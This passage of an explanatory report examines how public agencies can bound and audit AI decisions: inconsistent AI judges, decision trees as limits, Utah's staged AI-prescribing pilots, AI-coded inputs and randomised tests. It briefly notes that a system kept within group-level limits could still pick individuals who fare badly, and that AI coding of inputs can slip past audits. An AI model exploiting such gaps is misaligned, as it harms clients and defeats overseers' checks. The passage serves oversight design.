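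The contradictions also did not seem to come from difficulty with close calls. If a judge struggles only with people of nearly equal priority, the share of contradictory groups falls as the list gets longer, because most groups then contain people who are far apart in priority. For the language models, the share stayed about the same. The researchers recommend first testing a model on all 435 pairs from 30 people. If its answers often contradict each other, asking it about more pairs won't fix that, although it does make the final ranking more stable.

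These results are a poor guide to current systems. The models that produced the rankings had at most eight billion parameters, because confidential records could not leave the researchers' computers, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. The tests are still useful, but a model that ranked people alphabetically would pass both because, as Pokharel and colleagues point out, the tests cannot detect a judge with a consistent bias.

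A summary of an AI system's decisions is also less accurate when the system decides differently from run to run. Suppose the system chooses between two programmes and makes its usual choice for each client nine times out of ten. Two runs then agree for 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of clients. Even a perfect summary, which always gives the usual choice, has a fidelity of only 90%, because nothing in a client's record predicts when the system will depart from that choice. A tree used as the assignment rule always gives the same answer for the same record.

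### A tree as a limit

An office can use a tree to rule out an AI system's worst mistakes while letting the system use more information than the tree does. In the earlier example, training added 4, −2, 1 and 1 months of work for four equal groups. A system free to train anyone could, at worst, train only the group that loses two months, for an average loss of half a month across all clients. A tree could instead require training for the group that gains four months, forbid it for the group that loses two, and let the system decide for the two groups of older clients, who gain one month each. If training has the same effect on everyone in a group, the average gain would be between 1 and 1.5 months.

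Hidden selection can still lead the tree to require a harmful course. The limits also protect only group averages, so a system could pick the people within a group who do badly.

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah that gives AI limited authority to issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot covers only mild to moderate cases and refers severe or complex ones to a doctor. The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that any other medicine requires one of the company's clinicians. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows the company to do only what its written proposal describes, and bars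 it from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

Supervision loosens in stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
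3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral.

To move on, the company needs written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

These targets are less demanding than they sound because the numbers are small. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients has a serious event, the risk could still be as high as 3%, and if none of 500 does, it could be as high as 0.6%. Physicians may also agree more often because they see the AI's prescription without first writing their own. In the last stage, if two of 1,000 prescriptions in a month are harmful, the 10% sample has only a 19% chance of including at least one of them. The review of side effects has to catch any that the sample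 misses, and it depends on patients reporting their side effects.

For acne, these weaknesses are tolerable, since most mistakes show up within weeks and a doctor can correct them. The design would suit an employment office less well. Nolla expects the first two stages to take as little as 12 weeks, but an office that measures employment over two years would have no outcomes by then and could check only whether the AI agreed with caseworkers. In the Flemish and German simulations, caseworkers did no better than a lottery, so an AI system could agree with them 95% of the time and still do little better than a lottery itself. An office could keep the short list of options and the referrals, but it would need a randomised comparison before it loosened supervision.

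Utah's earlier pilot, which lets the company Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions, also combines a list with referrals. The list covers 191 common drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Under the rules described in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the AI must pass cases with conflicting information to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time. Letting people ask is important because a system may not recognise that a case lies outside its limits.

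### Discretion that moves into the inputs

Limits on an AI system are weaker if the system itself supplies the facts they depend on. Sunil reports that Nolla's app calculates an acne severity score from photographs. If that score determines who must see a doctor, a system that underestimates a severe case will also fail to send that patient to one.

The same thing can happen when a tree is the final rule. Suppose the tree splits clients by whether a health problem limits the work they can do. Those without such a problem go on a course, and the others get no programme for now. The man from the warehouse tells his caseworker that his back hurts after long shifts, but that he could drive a van. An AI system reads the caseworker's notes and has to enter "yes" or "no" for whether a health problem limits his work. Either answer is defensible, and the answer decides whether he gets the course.

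If 15% of 100,000 clients have notes that support either answer, the AI system's reading of those notes determines the programme for 15,000 people. That is three times as many as in the example of a summary with 95% fidelity, even though the software here follows the published tree for every client. An auditor who tested the tree with invented clients would find nothing wrong, because those tests start after the system has filled in the answers.

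Caseworkers have always had this discretion, as shown by the Arkansas assessor who recorded no foot problems for an amputee. But their habits differ, so a client may get a different answer from another caseworker. An AI system that misreads a phrase can repeat the mistake in every office, and an update to the system can change thousands of answers overnight while the printed tree stays the same.

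The cut-offs may also become unsuitable if caseworkers coded the answers in the old records and an AI system codes the new ones. A "yes" may no longer describe the same kind of people, and the estimated effects may no longer apply to them. Before fitting the tree, the office should recode the old notes with the same version of the AI system that will code the new ones.

Several checks would make this discretion visible again. The system can store the passage that supports each answer, and the client can confirm or correct the answer before the tree uses it. Staff can code a random sample of notes without seeing the system's answers, so that the office can compare error rates between groups, such as clients who did and did not use an interpreter. Staff can also run the system twice on the same notes and settle any answers that change. The simplest protection is to build the tree from facts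 that need little interpretation, such as age or months of past work, although these may leave out what matters most about a client.

### Could interview notes reduce hidden selection?

The same notes may contain some of the information that caseworkers acted on but that is missing from the data. If an AI system could turn the notes into data, the scores could adjust for that information even if the tree never used it.

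In the earlier example, training reduced everyone's time in work by a month but seemed to add 3.8 months, because caseworkers mostly assigned it to motivated clients. Suppose an AI system infers motivation from the notes, and its mistakes are unrelated to who got training. Comparing only clients with the same inferred motivation gives the following estimates.

| Readings that are correct | Estimated effect of training, months |
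|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | +3.8 |
| 80% | +2.5 |
| 90% | +1.2 |
| 95% | +0.3 |
| 100% | −1.0 |

Even if the system reads clients' motivation correctly 95% of the time, a harmful course still looks slightly helpful. The system misreads few clients, but caseworkers knew who was motivated and assigned them accordingly, so most of the motivated clients wrongly coded as unmotivated are in training. Notes that capture most of what caseworkers saw may therefore remove much less of the bias than one might expect.

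A further problem with real notes is that a caseworker who has already chosen the course may write that the client is "keen to learn" to justify the choice. Adjusting for such remarks could distort the comparison, and if they predict the choice almost perfectly, there is no overlap left between clients who were assigned to the course and those who weren't. Only notes written before the decision are safe to use, and even these may be longer for clients the caseworker already had in mind for a programme.

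The evidence so far is indirect. Caliendo and colleagues found that survey answers added little once detailed work histories were available. The same may be true of caseworkers' notes, although notes might also record the caseworker's own impression of a client. A direct test would use an experiment in which caseworkers also chose programmes for some clients, and check whether adjusting for their notes brings the estimate for those clients closer to the experimental result.

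### The case against a short tree

Some people will object that keeping the rule short harms the people it is meant to serve, because a tree with three questions ignores nearly everything in a client's file. The man from the warehouse may have a bad back, a driving licence and a brother who runs a delivery firm, and a capable AI system could take all three into account.

Choosing a readable rule can seem to sacrifice a lot of employment. In the German simulation, the depth-three tree yielded about four fewer days of employment per person than the best-score rule. For 100,000 people, that would add up to more than 1,100 years of employment, although chance errors probably inflate the difference.

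Field trials also give the objection some support. GeoMatch, which relies on complex predictions, raised refugees' employment in Switzerland, while the Zurich tree for choosing letters did not clearly outperform a random letter. These trials show that a rule can help people without being readable, provided somebody measures the results. They do not establish that complex rules work better, because nobody tested the two methods on the same task.

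An office can put the objection to the test. It can let an AI system propose a different programme whenever it disagrees with the tree, and then flip a coin to decide which of the two the client gets. If the system disagrees for 5,000 out of 100,000 clients, about 2,500 follow the tree and 2,500 follow the AI. With a standard deviation of ten months, the difference between them has a standard error of

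10 × √(1/2,500 + 1/2,500) ≈ 0.28 months

The office would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.8 months. Only clients whom the tree and the AI would assign to different programmes enter the draw, so the test is much more precise than one that compares all clients under each rule.

If the AI's choices turn out better, keeping to the tree for these clients would give the office a simpler rule, but fewer of them would find work. The office could look for what they have in common and add a question about it to the tree. If no short question captures it, the office could let the system decide in such cases and keep assigning a small share of them at random.
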